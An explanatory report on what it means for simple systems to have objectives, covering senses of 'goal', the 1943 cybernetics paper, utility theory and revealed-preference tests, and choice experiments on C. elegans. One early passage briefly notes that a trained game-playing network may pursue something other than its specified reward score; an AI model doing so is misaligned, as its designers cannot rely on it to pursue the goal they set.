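# Whether simple systems have objectives: utility functions and consciously represented goals

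## What "having an objective" can mean

An objective, or goal, is what a system is directed at. People have objectives, and scientists often write as if many simpler things do too. Biologists describe a bacterium as swimming in order to reach oxygen, and economists model a firm as maximising its profit. Aristotle asked whether living things can be understood on the model of tools and other made objects, and the question has come back with each new type of machine. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes the main options for the biological case. A statement that an organism has a goal may report an objective fact, reflect a human habit of seeing human purposes everywhere, or be a useful aid to research that is not literally true. Which of these is right depends a good deal on what "goal" means, and people use the word for at least six different things.

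A room thermostat is a useful first example because its workings are fully understood. In older mechanical thermostats, a strip of two bonded metals bends as it cools until it closes an electrical contact, which turns the heater on. As the room warms, the strip straightens and the contact opens, turning the heater off. The dial sets the temperature at which the contact closes, so with the dial at 20 degrees, the room stays near 20 degrees.

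People can agree on everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it has an objective, because they mean different things by the word. In one sense, a thermostat set to 20 degrees has the objective of keeping the room at 20 degrees. If somebody opens a window and the room cools, the heater comes on and the temperature climbs back. In another sense, it has no objective. Its metal strip responds only to the strip's own temperature, so a candle under the thermostat will keep the heater off while the room freezes. If the heater breaks, the thermostat closes its contact and does nothing else, whereas a cold person would look for a blanket.

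### Six senses of the phrase

In the least demanding sense, a system has an objective if a utility function fits its choices. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. If a thermostat's options are "heater on" and "heater off", and temperatures closer to 20 degrees get higher numbers, its switching roughly matches that of a system maximising those numbers. Economists say that such a system behaves "as if" it were maximising, without claiming anything about what goes on inside it.

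"Having an objective" can instead mean that the system returns to a certain state after a disturbance. This is a claim about causes, and the open window is a test of it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose work Okasha reviews, named two marks of such a system. The first is plasticity, meaning that the system can reach the end state by different routes and from different starting points. The second is persistence, meaning that internal adjustments keep it on course despite disturbances. His example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. Nagel needed a further condition to exclude a marble in a bowl, which he thought has no goal even though it also comes to rest at the same place from many starting points.

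A system can also have an objective because of its history, if somebody built it for a certain effect or natural selection favoured it for one. A thermostat whose contact has fused shut was still built to hold a temperature, even though it no longer does. A behaviour's purpose can also differ from the state it maintains. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that this movement keeps the brightness around them roughly constant. Wright thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks natural selection more likely favoured it because it helped them escape predators. On either account, the plankton hold the light level constant but evolved to do so for another reason.

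A system may also have a goal in the sense that treating it as having one predicts its behavior well. Someone who assumes that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18 can predict that the heater will start, without knowing about the metal strip inside the thermostat. Philosophers call this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance.

The two remaining senses concern the system's internal states. The system may contain a representation of the goal, meaning an inner state that stands for the goal and that the system uses because it stands for the goal. The dial of a mechanical thermostat is a doubtful example, but a digital thermostat is a better one because it stores the number 20 in memory and compares it with a sensor reading. Finally, the system may be conscious of the goal, so that there is something it is like for the system to aim at it, though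 few people believe this of thermostats.

Different fields use the same words in different senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. According to Okasha, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr called both the development of an embryo and the swimming of a bacterium "goal-directed", and kept the word "purposive" for animals that mentally represent what they are seeking. Researchers on animal minds use "goal-directed" only for that narrower group. One of them could therefore deny that an animal's behaviour is goal-directed while Mayr affirmed it, even if they agreed about the animal itself.

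### Representing, planning and being conscious

People often do all three at once. A person who wants to be at the station by nine has the station in mind, compares the bus with a taxi, and is aware of doing so. But the three do not always occur together.

The digital thermostat has representations but does not plan. Its sensor reading represents the room's temperature and can be wrong, as the candle example shows. The stored 20 represents something in a different way, because it is the temperature the room is meant to reach, so it isn't mistaken when the room is at 17 degrees. The device uses this target only by subtracting one number from another and closing a switch. It does not plan because planning means choosing an action by comparing the predicted outcomes of several actions, and the thermostat makes no predictions.

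A satellite navigation device plans by working out how long each of several routes would take and picking the shortest. It can do this only because its memory represents the roads and the destination. So planning requires representation, but a system can represent something without planning. Hardly anyone thinks the device is conscious of the destination. A person with a toothache, however, can consciously want the pain to stop without comparing any courses of action at that moment. Evidence that an animal or a machine stores a target is therefore not enough to show that it plans, and evidence that it plans is not enough to show that it is conscious.

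### The systems under discussion

This report returns to six systems, and comparing them distinguishes most senses of "having an objective". The thermostat is the simplest, and engineers understand it completely. A bacterium that swims towards sugar or oxygen has no nervous system and no designer, but it has an evolutionary history. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and usually has 302 neurons. It chooses between foods, and experimenters can check whether its choices are consistent with one another. A rat can learn to press a lever for food. Experimenters can then make the food unpleasant to the rat and see whether it still presses, to test whether anything in the rat represents the food.

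The other two systems are artificial and learn through training. A game-playing neural network learns by trial and error to earn a higher score, which engineers specify in a reward function, but the trained network may pursue something other than that score. A language model learns to predict text, and its developers usually train it further on ratings of its answers. It is the only one of the six that can produce sentences about its own goals, though how strongly those sentences count as evidence is a separate question.

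### The 1943 paper and its first critics

Much of the modern argument goes back to a seven-page paper written during the Second World War by Norbert Wiener, Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. With Rosenblueth, they extended this idea to animals and people. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

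In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal structure. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

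They thought that some machines fail this test. Designers make a roulette wheel so that it will have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but it does not move towards any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does pass, and they described its purpose as intrinsic to the machine. They revived "teleological", an old philosophical term for what happens for the sake of an end, to describe behaviour that signals from the goal keep correcting (negative feedback). They then ranked such behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone. They suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction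 they can manage.

This short paper uses several of the six senses. Rosenblueth and colleagues traced the concept of purpose to the awareness of voluntary action. A person lifting a glass of water selects the purpose, and the muscles follow automatically. That is close to a conscious aim. Their definition, however, depends on how an observer may interpret the behaviour, and their favourite example has its goal because of feedback. Their treatment of the clock shows that they did not think being built for something was enough to make behaviour purposeful. They admitted that the definition was vague but kept the concept because it was useful, and they had some reason to. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots, corrects too hard and swings more and more widely. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, do much the same when they carry a glass to the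 mouth. From this, Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in purposeful movement. The parallel is good evidence that machines and bodies can share a mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether the machine has a purpose in the same sense as the patient.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, connects the paper with an earlier group of philosophers and psychologists around Harvard, including Ralph Barton Perry and Edwin Holt, whose seminars Wiener had attended. They thought purpose lay in how a whole organism behaves towards things around it, and denied that it was hidden in the head. Holt imagined a swimming creature with one light receptor wired to a fin on the opposite side, so that the creature could only turn in circles. With a second receptor and fin, it would swim towards the light, and Holt thought that only then would its behaviour refer to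 something outside itself.

The best-known early criticism came from the philosopher Richard Taylor in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had given the earlier paper an importance that few readers had seen in it at first. Some of his objections were about wording. The earlier paper defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and he pointed out that a perfectly static object would then "behave" whenever other things moved around it. A more serious difficulty was how anyone could tell what an inanimate thing's goal is without tacitly bringing in people's purposes. In ordinary use, having a purpose involves wanting something and believing that one's behaviour will help to bring it about. If so, torpedoes have purposes only under the new meaning that the paper gave the word.

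In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything in their paper. They also widened their classification to include, as Nahas notes, passive purposeful behaviour such as the movement of a compass needle. That can only have strengthened the suspicion that the word "purpose" had changed its meaning, since few people would ordinarily say that a compass has one. This objection shows that the cybernetic definition does not match what people usually mean by the word, but a torpedo that steers by its target still differs from a gun, whatever one calls the difference.

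### The main positions

Later writers have mostly built on one of the six senses. Economists of the "as if" school hold that having a utility function just means choosing consistently. Nagel sided with the cyberneticians and held that a person, plant or machine has a goal because of how its parts are organised. Mayr replied that feedback only improves precision, and that a process has a goal because an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides it to an end point. Daniel Dennett, who popularised the intentional stance, ties having goals to being predictable as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Many researchers who study animal minds require an inner representation of the goal that helps produce the behaviour. Others take conscious pursuit of a goal as the model and think simpler systems have goals only by analogy. Nahas argues that goals belong primarily to living agents and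 that the purposes of machines derive from them. Sceptics hold that people project goals onto nature, though some think the projection is worth keeping as a tool.

Testing each account against clear cases does not settle the matter, because writers disagree about which things have goals. Okasha observes that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they knew which things do, apart from a few problem cases. But Nagel objected that Mayr's account would count the knee reflex as having a goal, which Nagel thought it obviously did not. Nagel also read Mayr as wanting to include the clock, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had ruled out.

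## How consistent choices define a utility function

In the least demanding sense, a system has an objective if some utility function fits its choices. The choices alone are enough to build such a function. Suppose a person who is offered foods two at a time picks A over B, B over C, and A over C. If each food gets one point for itself and one for every food it beats, A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1. In each pair, the person picked the food with the higher number, so these numbers are a utility function for the person's choices.

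For any finite list of options, a person's preferences can be represented by numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options, if the preferences meet two conditions. They must be complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the person instead preferred C to A, A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

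The numbers 100, 2 and 1 fit the three choices just as well, because they put the foods in the same order. Economists call this kind of utility function ordinal, because only the order of the numbers has meaning. The 100 therefore doesn't mean that the person likes A fifty times as much as B. Someone who loves A and barely prefers B to C would make the same three choices as someone who likes A slightly more than B and B slightly more than C.

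### Lotteries and cardinal utility

Choices between gambles can reveal more than the order of someone's preferences. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered choices between lotteries, which give each of several outcomes with a known probability. Textbooks now usually state their conditions on these choices as four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries as well as to single outcomes. The third, continuity, requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B for certain. The fourth, independence, requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. For example, someone who prefers lottery L to lottery M must also prefer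 a coin flip that gives L on heads and N on tails to one that gives M on heads and N on tails, because the two gambles differ only when the coin lands heads.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person's preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

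Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. A utility scale needs two fixed points, so let A have a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since the person is indifferent between B and the lottery, B must also have a utility of 0.7.

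That number constrains choices the person has not yet faced. A 50% chance of B (otherwise C) is worth 0.35 and a 30% chance of A (otherwise C) is worth 0.3, so the person should prefer the chance of B. This follows from independence, which lets us replace B with the lottery the person finds equally good, a 70% chance of A (otherwise C). A 50% chance of that lottery is a 35% chance of A. If the person chooses the 30% chance of A instead, their choices violate the axioms and no utility function fits them.

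The numbers 100, 2 and 1 no longer work, because somebody with those utilities would give up B for a 2% chance of A. But 30, 27 and 20 do work, because they are the original 1, 0.7 and 0 multiplied by ten, with twenty added. Under the theorem, we can multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The ratios between differences stay fixed, so on both scales the step from C to B is seven thirds of the step from B to A. Economists call a utility function with this property cardinal.

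The theorem does not show that cardinal utility measures how strongly a person likes something. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, note that most economists would find it meaningless to ask whether one situation gives a person twice as much utility as another. The question matters only to someone who wants to use the numbers to measure satisfaction or to compare people. The numbers depend on a person's caution about risk as well as their liking. A cautious person whose liking for B is exactly halfway between their liking for C and for A might still insist on a 70% chance of A before giving up B.

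### Testing purchases for consistency

Lotteries only work with choosers who respond to odds. Economists have another method that uses ordinary purchases. It relies on revealed preference, a preference inferred from what someone chose when other options were available. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the method to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson hoped to remove utility from economics, mainly because most economists thought that nobody could measure it. He wanted to explain how purchases respond to prices using only a restriction on observable choices. Roughly, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when they could afford another must not buy the second bundle when they can afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the restriction to chains of choices and showed that it then implied everything about purchases that economists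 had derived from ordinal utility.

Researchers now test a version called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, which also allows for indifference. A purchase reveals that the shopper finds the chosen bundle at least as good as every other bundle they could have afforded. Purchases can form a chain in which x is revealed at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z. GARP requires that if such a chain leads from x to z, the shopper never buys z when x would have cost less.

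Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing*, explain the test with a shopper who has 8 dollars to spend each day on oranges and apples. On Monday, oranges cost 2 dollars and apples 1 dollar, and the shopper buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 2 oranges and 3 apples.

| Bundle | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
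|---|---|---|
| 3 oranges, 2 apples | 8 (bought) | 7 |
| 2 oranges, 3 apples | 7 | 8 (bought) |

On Monday, the shopper bought 3 oranges and 2 apples but could have bought 2 oranges and 4 apples for the same money, so the shopper must consider the first bundle at least as good as the second. If more fruit is always better, the first bundle must also be strictly better than 2 oranges and 3 apples. On Tuesday, the shopper bought 2 oranges and 3 apples but could have bought 4 oranges and 2 apples for the same money. By the same reasoning, 2 oranges and 3 apples must be strictly better than 3 oranges and 2 apples. No utility function fits both choices, because it would have to give each of the two purchased bundles a higher number than the other.

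This argument assumes that the shopper's tastes did not change between purchases and that the shopper prefers more to less. Without the second assumption, a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any set of purchases.

Failing GARP therefore rules out a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that passing it is enough to guarantee one. Afriat's theorem covers any finite record of prices and purchases. The record satisfies GARP if and only if it fits some utility function that rises as the amounts of the goods rise. The theorem also provides a way to build the function. For each purchase i, one looks for a utility U_i and a positive number λ_i, which is roughly the utility of an extra dollar at that point. For every pair of purchases i and j, these numbers must satisfy

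U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i × (cost of bundle j at prices i − cost of bundle i at prices i).

For the purchases in the table, the difference in cost is 7 − 8 = −1 both times. The conditions are therefore U_2 ≤ U_1 − λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 − λ_2, so each utility would have to be smaller than the other.

If the shopper had instead bought 6 oranges and 1 apple on Tuesday, also for 8 dollars, the contradiction would disappear. That bundle would have cost 13 dollars on Monday, so Monday's purchase doesn't show that the shopper preferred 3 oranges and 2 apples to it. The conditions become U_2 ≤ U_1 + 5λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 − λ_2, which hold if U_1 is 0, U_2 is 1 and both λs are 1. Each purchase then gives a formula for the value of x oranges and y apples, 2x + y − 8 for Monday and x + 2y − 7 for Tuesday. The bundle's utility is the smaller of the two values. This function fits both purchases. On Monday, no bundle the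 shopper could afford scores more than 0, the score of 3 oranges and 2 apples. On Tuesday, no affordable bundle scores more than 1, the score of 6 oranges and 1 apple.

Economists use fitted utility functions to predict choices they have not observed, usually after assuming a particular mathematical form. If both fruits cost a dollar and the budget is still 8, the function just built predicts 4.5 oranges and 3.5 apples. But the conditions also hold if U_2 and λ_2 are both 2, and the resulting function predicts 6 oranges and 2 apples. Many functions fit the two purchases, and further purchases at other prices would narrow them down.

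A chooser may fail GARP only slightly, and Afriat proposed an efficiency index to measure this. To calculate it, one shrinks the budgets used to work out what else the chooser could have afforded until the contradictions disappear. The index is the fraction of the budget that remains, so 1 means no violation. In the table's example it is 0.875, because the contradictions disappear when the shopper's 8 dollars are reduced to 7, which would buy the other bundle with nothing left over. Katzen and colleagues report that researchers have used the index to compare patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe and to relate children's consistency to their mathematical ability.

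A perfect score is weak evidence of how the chooser decides. Katzen and colleagues call this kind of consistency technical rationality. They stress that it doesn't require reasoning, and the nematode worms they studied pass the test.

### What the numbers describe

As Beck observes, Samuelson tried to do without utility but ended up giving economists tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Economists and philosophers still disagree about what those functions describe. On the behaviourist reading, a utility function only summarises choices, so the value of 0.7 for B in the lottery example doesn't explain why the person chooses B over a coin toss between A and C. On the mentalist reading, the function describes preferences, which are mental states that help to cause the choices. Okasha (2015) notes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers typically take the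 mentalist view and economists the behaviourist one.

The best argument for behaviourism starts from the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Afriat, neither of which refers to minds. A utility function exists whenever choices are consistent, whatever produced them, so the claim that it also describes an inner cause needs further evidence. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The case for mindless economics* (2008), arguing, in Dietrich and List's summary, that choices are the only evidence that should count in economics and that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.

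Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories concern how ancient people lived. Economists could likewise observe only choices and still treat them as evidence of something else. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests that a choice reveals something.

Dietrich and List argue for mentalism by analogy with physics. Scientists normally accept that the things their best theories refer to are real, even if nobody can observe them directly, as with electrons. The best theories of economic choice refer to things that play the part of preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real too, unless there is some separate reason to doubt those theories. Dietrich and List use these terms for states that play a certain role, such as motivating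 action, and leave aside whether the states are conscious.

The analogy between utility functions and electrons is weaker than it looks. Physicists could have found that no theory with electrons fitted their observations, but any consistent set of choices is mathematically guaranteed to have a utility function, whatever is going on inside the chooser. A utility function's appearance in a successful theory is therefore poor evidence for a matching inner state. Mentalists have a better argument when two explanations fit the same choices and only one is true.

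Dietrich and List borrow an example of inconsistent choices from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness or may want the host's approval. Both explanations fit the choices, but they can differ in what the guest would truthfully report and how the guest would behave elsewhere. A behaviourist can restore consistency by redescribing the options, so that "the largest apple on offer" counts as a different option from the same apple beside a larger one. But unlimited redescription could make any behaviour look consistent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use a related framework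 to show that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though perhaps trivial ones.

The need for detailed descriptions is also the basis of an argument for behaviourism. In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma (2021) imagines a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to keep her nerves steady for an important meeting. To fit both choices with one ranking, a theorist has to rank options such as "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before an important meeting". Ordinary desires are much less specific. On the relaxed day the woman likes the taste of coffee, and there is little evidence that she has formed any view about tea before meetings. Thoma concludes that the theory's detailed preferences are patterns in choice and that the woman need not have them in mind.

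Beck replies that a preference could be the whole process that makes the woman choose as she does, including the parts she is unaware of. Suppose a theorist sees her only on relaxed days and concludes that she always ranks coffee above tea. That ranking fits every choice observed so far, but it misdescribes how she decides because it leaves out her sensitivity to meetings. A behaviourist might reasonably answer that preferences cover the choices she would make as well as those she has made. But this makes a preference a standing tendency, and something about her must explain why she has it.

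Beliefs are a more serious difficulty for behaviourists. In another of Thoma's examples, which Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste after mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would probably predict Sam's next choice wrongly. Someone who loves wasabi and knows what it is could make the same choice as someone who loves avocado and is mistaken. Choices therefore reveal preferences only together with assumptions about beliefs. The fruit example tacitly assumed that the shopper knew the prices and what was on sale. Economists cannot avoid the problem by working out the beliefs first, because inferring beliefs from behaviour requires knowing the preferences.

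In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. In his view, its defenders had turned the fair demand that economic theories be testable into a mistaken ban on mentioning subjective states. He thought game theory showed the mistake especially clearly. A player needs preferences over the possible results, but the result also depends on the other players' moves, so the player may never get to choose between one result and another.

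Thoma replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) by accepting what she calls a limited mentalism. The theorist must describe the options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs, so Sam chose what Sam took to be avocado cream. The preference itself can still be a pattern in choices between options described this way. Beck reports an objection from the philosopher Francesco Guala that this brings back the psychology behaviourists wanted to exclude. Thoma's reply keeps a behavioural meaning for "preference", but it gives up the claim that choices alone define a utility function, which then also depends on a description of the options as the chooser sees them. An animal or a machine may be unable to report how it sees the options, so the researcher has to supply that description.

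Okasha thinks the better reading depends on what the theory is for. He prefers the mentalist reading for describing how people choose, but argues that advice on how to choose needs the behaviourist one. The lottery case shows why. If utilities summarise preferences, advice to maximise expected utility amounts to advice to keep one's preferences consistent, and the axioms define what consistency requires. But if utilities measure how strongly a person wants things, the theorem gives no reason to maximise their average rather than play safe.

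Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both readings. He argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different cases. Fragility is also a disposition with different causes. A wine glass and a dry biscuit both break when dropped, but for different physical reasons. On Guala's account, consistent choices can be evidence of something real about the chooser. But two choosers with the same utility function may work quite differently inside, so we could not infer how either works from the function alone.

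## Choice experiments on worms and slime moulds

The nematode *C. elegans* is a good animal for studying what produces consistent choices, because researchers can test its choices and record from its individual neurons. In the wild it lives mainly in rotting fruit and plant stems, where it eats bacteria. Some species of bacteria make it grow faster than others, and some kill it. Katzen and colleagues therefore expected evolution to have made its food choices efficient, and so consistent.

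### Prices and purchases for a worm

In one experiment, worms chose between two species of bacteria, a high-quality food and a medium-quality food on which worms grow slightly more slowly. Some of the worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods. The others had eaten only standard laboratory bacteria.

GARP, the test for consistent purchases, requires prices and a budget. To create these, Katzen and colleagues clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying each food, and left its head free to swing between them. *C. elegans* swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, and the researchers treated each contraction as a unit of money. If a stream holds twice as many bacteria, each contraction brings in twice as much food, so the price is half as high. The worm can't use the same contraction in both streams, so it faces the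 same kind of trade-off as a shopper with a fixed budget.

Each worm fed for 12 minutes at one pair of densities. The experiment used seven pairs, with 6 to 28 worms from each group at each pair. Each pair defines a budget line, the set of all the mixtures a worm could get by dividing its contractions between the streams.

At equal densities, both groups made most of their contractions on the high-quality food, and this preference was stronger in the worms that already knew the two foods. As the high-quality food became scarcer relative to the medium-quality food, the worms made fewer contractions on it, and when it was scarce enough, both groups made most of their contractions on the medium-quality food. Katzen and colleagues averaged the choices at each pair of densities and found no GARP violation in either group.

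A utility function that economists often use for human shoppers also fitted the averages closely. If h and m are the amounts of high-quality and medium-quality food, it is

U = (β × h^ρ + (1 − β) × m^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number β is the weight on the high-quality food, and ρ describes how easily one food can replace the other. If ρ is 1, a chooser swaps the foods at a fixed rate and normally takes only the food that gives more utility for the same budget. A lower ρ favours mixtures. The worms usually ate some of both foods, which fits a ρ below 1. Both β and ρ were higher in the worms with experience of the two foods.

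### How hard the test was to pass

A chooser can easily pass GARP by luck. The shopper who bought oranges and apples at swapped prices failed the test only because both purchases were lopsided. To fail at those prices, a shopper has to spend more than two-thirds of the money on oranges on Monday and more than two-thirds on apples on Tuesday, buying mostly the more expensive fruit each day. A shopper who divides the money at random has a one-in-three chance of doing each, and so fails only one time in nine.

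The worms' test was barely harder. Katzen and colleagues simulated a million sets of random choices on their seven budget lines, and 87 per cent passed. There were few lines, and the experimenters had placed two of them close together to show that a high enough price could make worms choose the medium-quality food. On a set of 11 lines that researchers often use with people, only 6 per cent of sets of random choices passed.

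Katzen and colleagues tested worms on only seven of the lines and predicted their choices on the other 11. They fitted a curve to the results from those seven, showing how the share of contractions spent on the high-quality food rose with its relative density, and based the predictions on it. The predicted choices had no violations, and when the simulation allowed for variation among the worms, at least 98 per cent of the simulated sets passed.

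That result adds less than it seems to. Katzen and colleagues also proved that, with two goods, a chooser always satisfies GARP if the share it spends on a good never falls when that good becomes relatively cheaper. The worms' curve rises throughout, so choices read off it will satisfy GARP on any set of budget lines.

The proof also covers a completely flat curve. A worm that ignores the bacteria and swings its head evenly spends half its contractions in each stream. If the high-quality food has a density of 2 and the other a density of 1, this worm gets 1 unit of the first and half a unit of the second. If the densities are swapped, it gets half a unit of the first and 1 unit of the second. At the original densities, the second mixture would have required a quarter of the worm's contractions for the high-quality food and all of them for the other, which is more than it has. Its first choice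 therefore doesn't reveal a preference over the second mixture, and the same holds in reverse. This worm even has a utility function, the product of the two amounts, which an even split always maximizes, so it would pass GARP perfectly without responding to food at all.

The averaging matters for the same reason. Each real worm faced only one budget line, so no individual could choose inconsistently across lines. If every worm had divided its contractions at random, the average for each line would have been close to one half, much like the indifferent worm's. The 87 per cent figure comes from a single random choice on each line, so it probably understates how often averages from worms choosing at random would pass.

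The real worms were not choosing at random, since their averages changed a great deal with density and shifted with experience. The experiment is good evidence that worms weigh the quality of a food against the effort of eating it, but the absence of GARP violations adds little to that evidence.

### What happens inside the worm

The worms contracted their throats at nearly the same rate in both streams, but the time their heads spent in each stream varied. A crawling worm swings its head from side to side and bends further towards the side where an attractive smell is getting stronger. Katzen and colleagues propose that this way of steering produces the consistent choices. Some sensory neurons would cut a bend short when the food gets worse, and others would extend it when the food gets better. If the combined effect grows steadily with the difference between the streams, the share of time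 spent in a stream will rise with its relative density, and the choices will satisfy GARP. The worm would not have to compare the total value of different mixtures.

They also looked for a neuron whose activity followed the fitted utility. The best candidate was AWC, a pair of smell-sensitive neurons that shorten head bends when experimenters activate them artificially. AWC became active when high-quality food gave way to medium-quality food, and the response was stronger in worms that knew both foods. But across the seven pairs of densities, its activity did not track the utility of the mixture the worms chose, their preference, or any other measure of value the experimenters tried. It peaked when the two foods were about equally dense, where density does not indicate which food is better. Katzen and colleagues suggest that AWC responds to differences in quality that the worm has learned.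 The worm has 11 other pairs of neurons that respond to bacteria, so something else in it may track utility, though the proposed mechanism would work without a utility signal.

Katzen and colleagues argue that an organism that maximises utility also maximises subjective value, since it is reasonable to maximise only what is valued. They do not claim that the worms reason. The worm that ignores its food is a counterexample to their argument, because it maximises a utility function without valuing anything in the streams.

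It is also unclear what the real worms were maximising. A worm maximising its total food would have stayed in the denser stream, and one maximising its high-quality food would have stayed in the stream that carried it. Simple estimates of growth also fail to explain why they ate from both streams. The worms may benefit from variety, or may keep checking the other side in case something better appears. Or a worm may sense the border too late to stop its head from crossing it. In that case, the low ρ in the utility function would partly reflect the mechanics of head movement, although some worms fed almost entirely on one side.

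### Smells that upset a worm's preferences

The experiment offered only two foods, so it could not show whether worms ever prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, tested this with smells and tastes that attract worms. They put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with a different option on each side, and counted how many went to each. They tested 378 pairs of options, made up of various doses of seven substances and a blank.

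The worms were mostly consistent. In over 85 per cent of pairs, they preferred the substance that attracted more worms when offered alone. Preferences formed a circle in about 3 per cent of the 243 sets of three substances that could be classified reliably. Iwanir and colleagues caution that these percentages depend on which substances are tested. But one circle appeared consistently in repeated experiments, with worms preferring trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

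A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose a third of the worms rank three smells A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues took the few worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole instead of diacetyl and gave them the choice again. Most of them went to diacetyl, so they were not a subgroup with a stable preference for trimethylthiazole.

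The explanation seems to be that one smell can change how worms respond to another. A weak background of diacetyl made trimethylthiazole much less attractive, and a moderate one made worms avoid it. A background of trimethylthiazole had no such effect on the attraction of diacetyl. In recordings from the worms' sensory neurons, activity in AWC, which makes worms turn, rose when trimethylthiazole was added to a background of diacetyl, but not when diacetyl was added to a background of trimethylthiazole. Because diacetyl makes trimethylthiazole less attractive, worms can choose diacetyl over it, even though they choose isoamyl alcohol over diacetyl and trimethylthiazole over isoamyl alcohol.

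Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, tested a different requirement, independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a preference between A and B should stay the same when a third option, C, becomes available. The polite dinner guest who takes the medium apple only when there is a larger one on the plate breaks this rule. Cohen and colleagues put a more attractive smell A and a less attractive smell B in a dish, then added a third smell at increasing strengths.

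In most combinations, the third smell made no difference to the preference between A and B. The exceptions occurred when the third smell acted on a neuron that detects A but not B. For example, both AWC neurons detect benzaldehyde, while a different pair of neurons detects pyrazine. Worms normally preferred benzaldehyde to pyrazine, but adding butanone, which only one of the AWC neurons detects, could reverse the preference.

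Cohen and colleagues explain this with a model in which a neuron's response to one smell is divided by a total that includes the other smells it detects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the two AWC neurons each contribute 6 to the value of benzaldehyde, making 12, while pyrazine has a value of 9. If butanone reduces one neuron's contribution from 6 to 2, benzaldehyde's value falls to 8 and the worm prefers pyrazine. If another smell instead gets its value of 12 from four neurons contributing 3 each, and butanone reduces one contribution from 3 to 1, the total falls only to 10 and the worm still prefers that smell to pyrazine.

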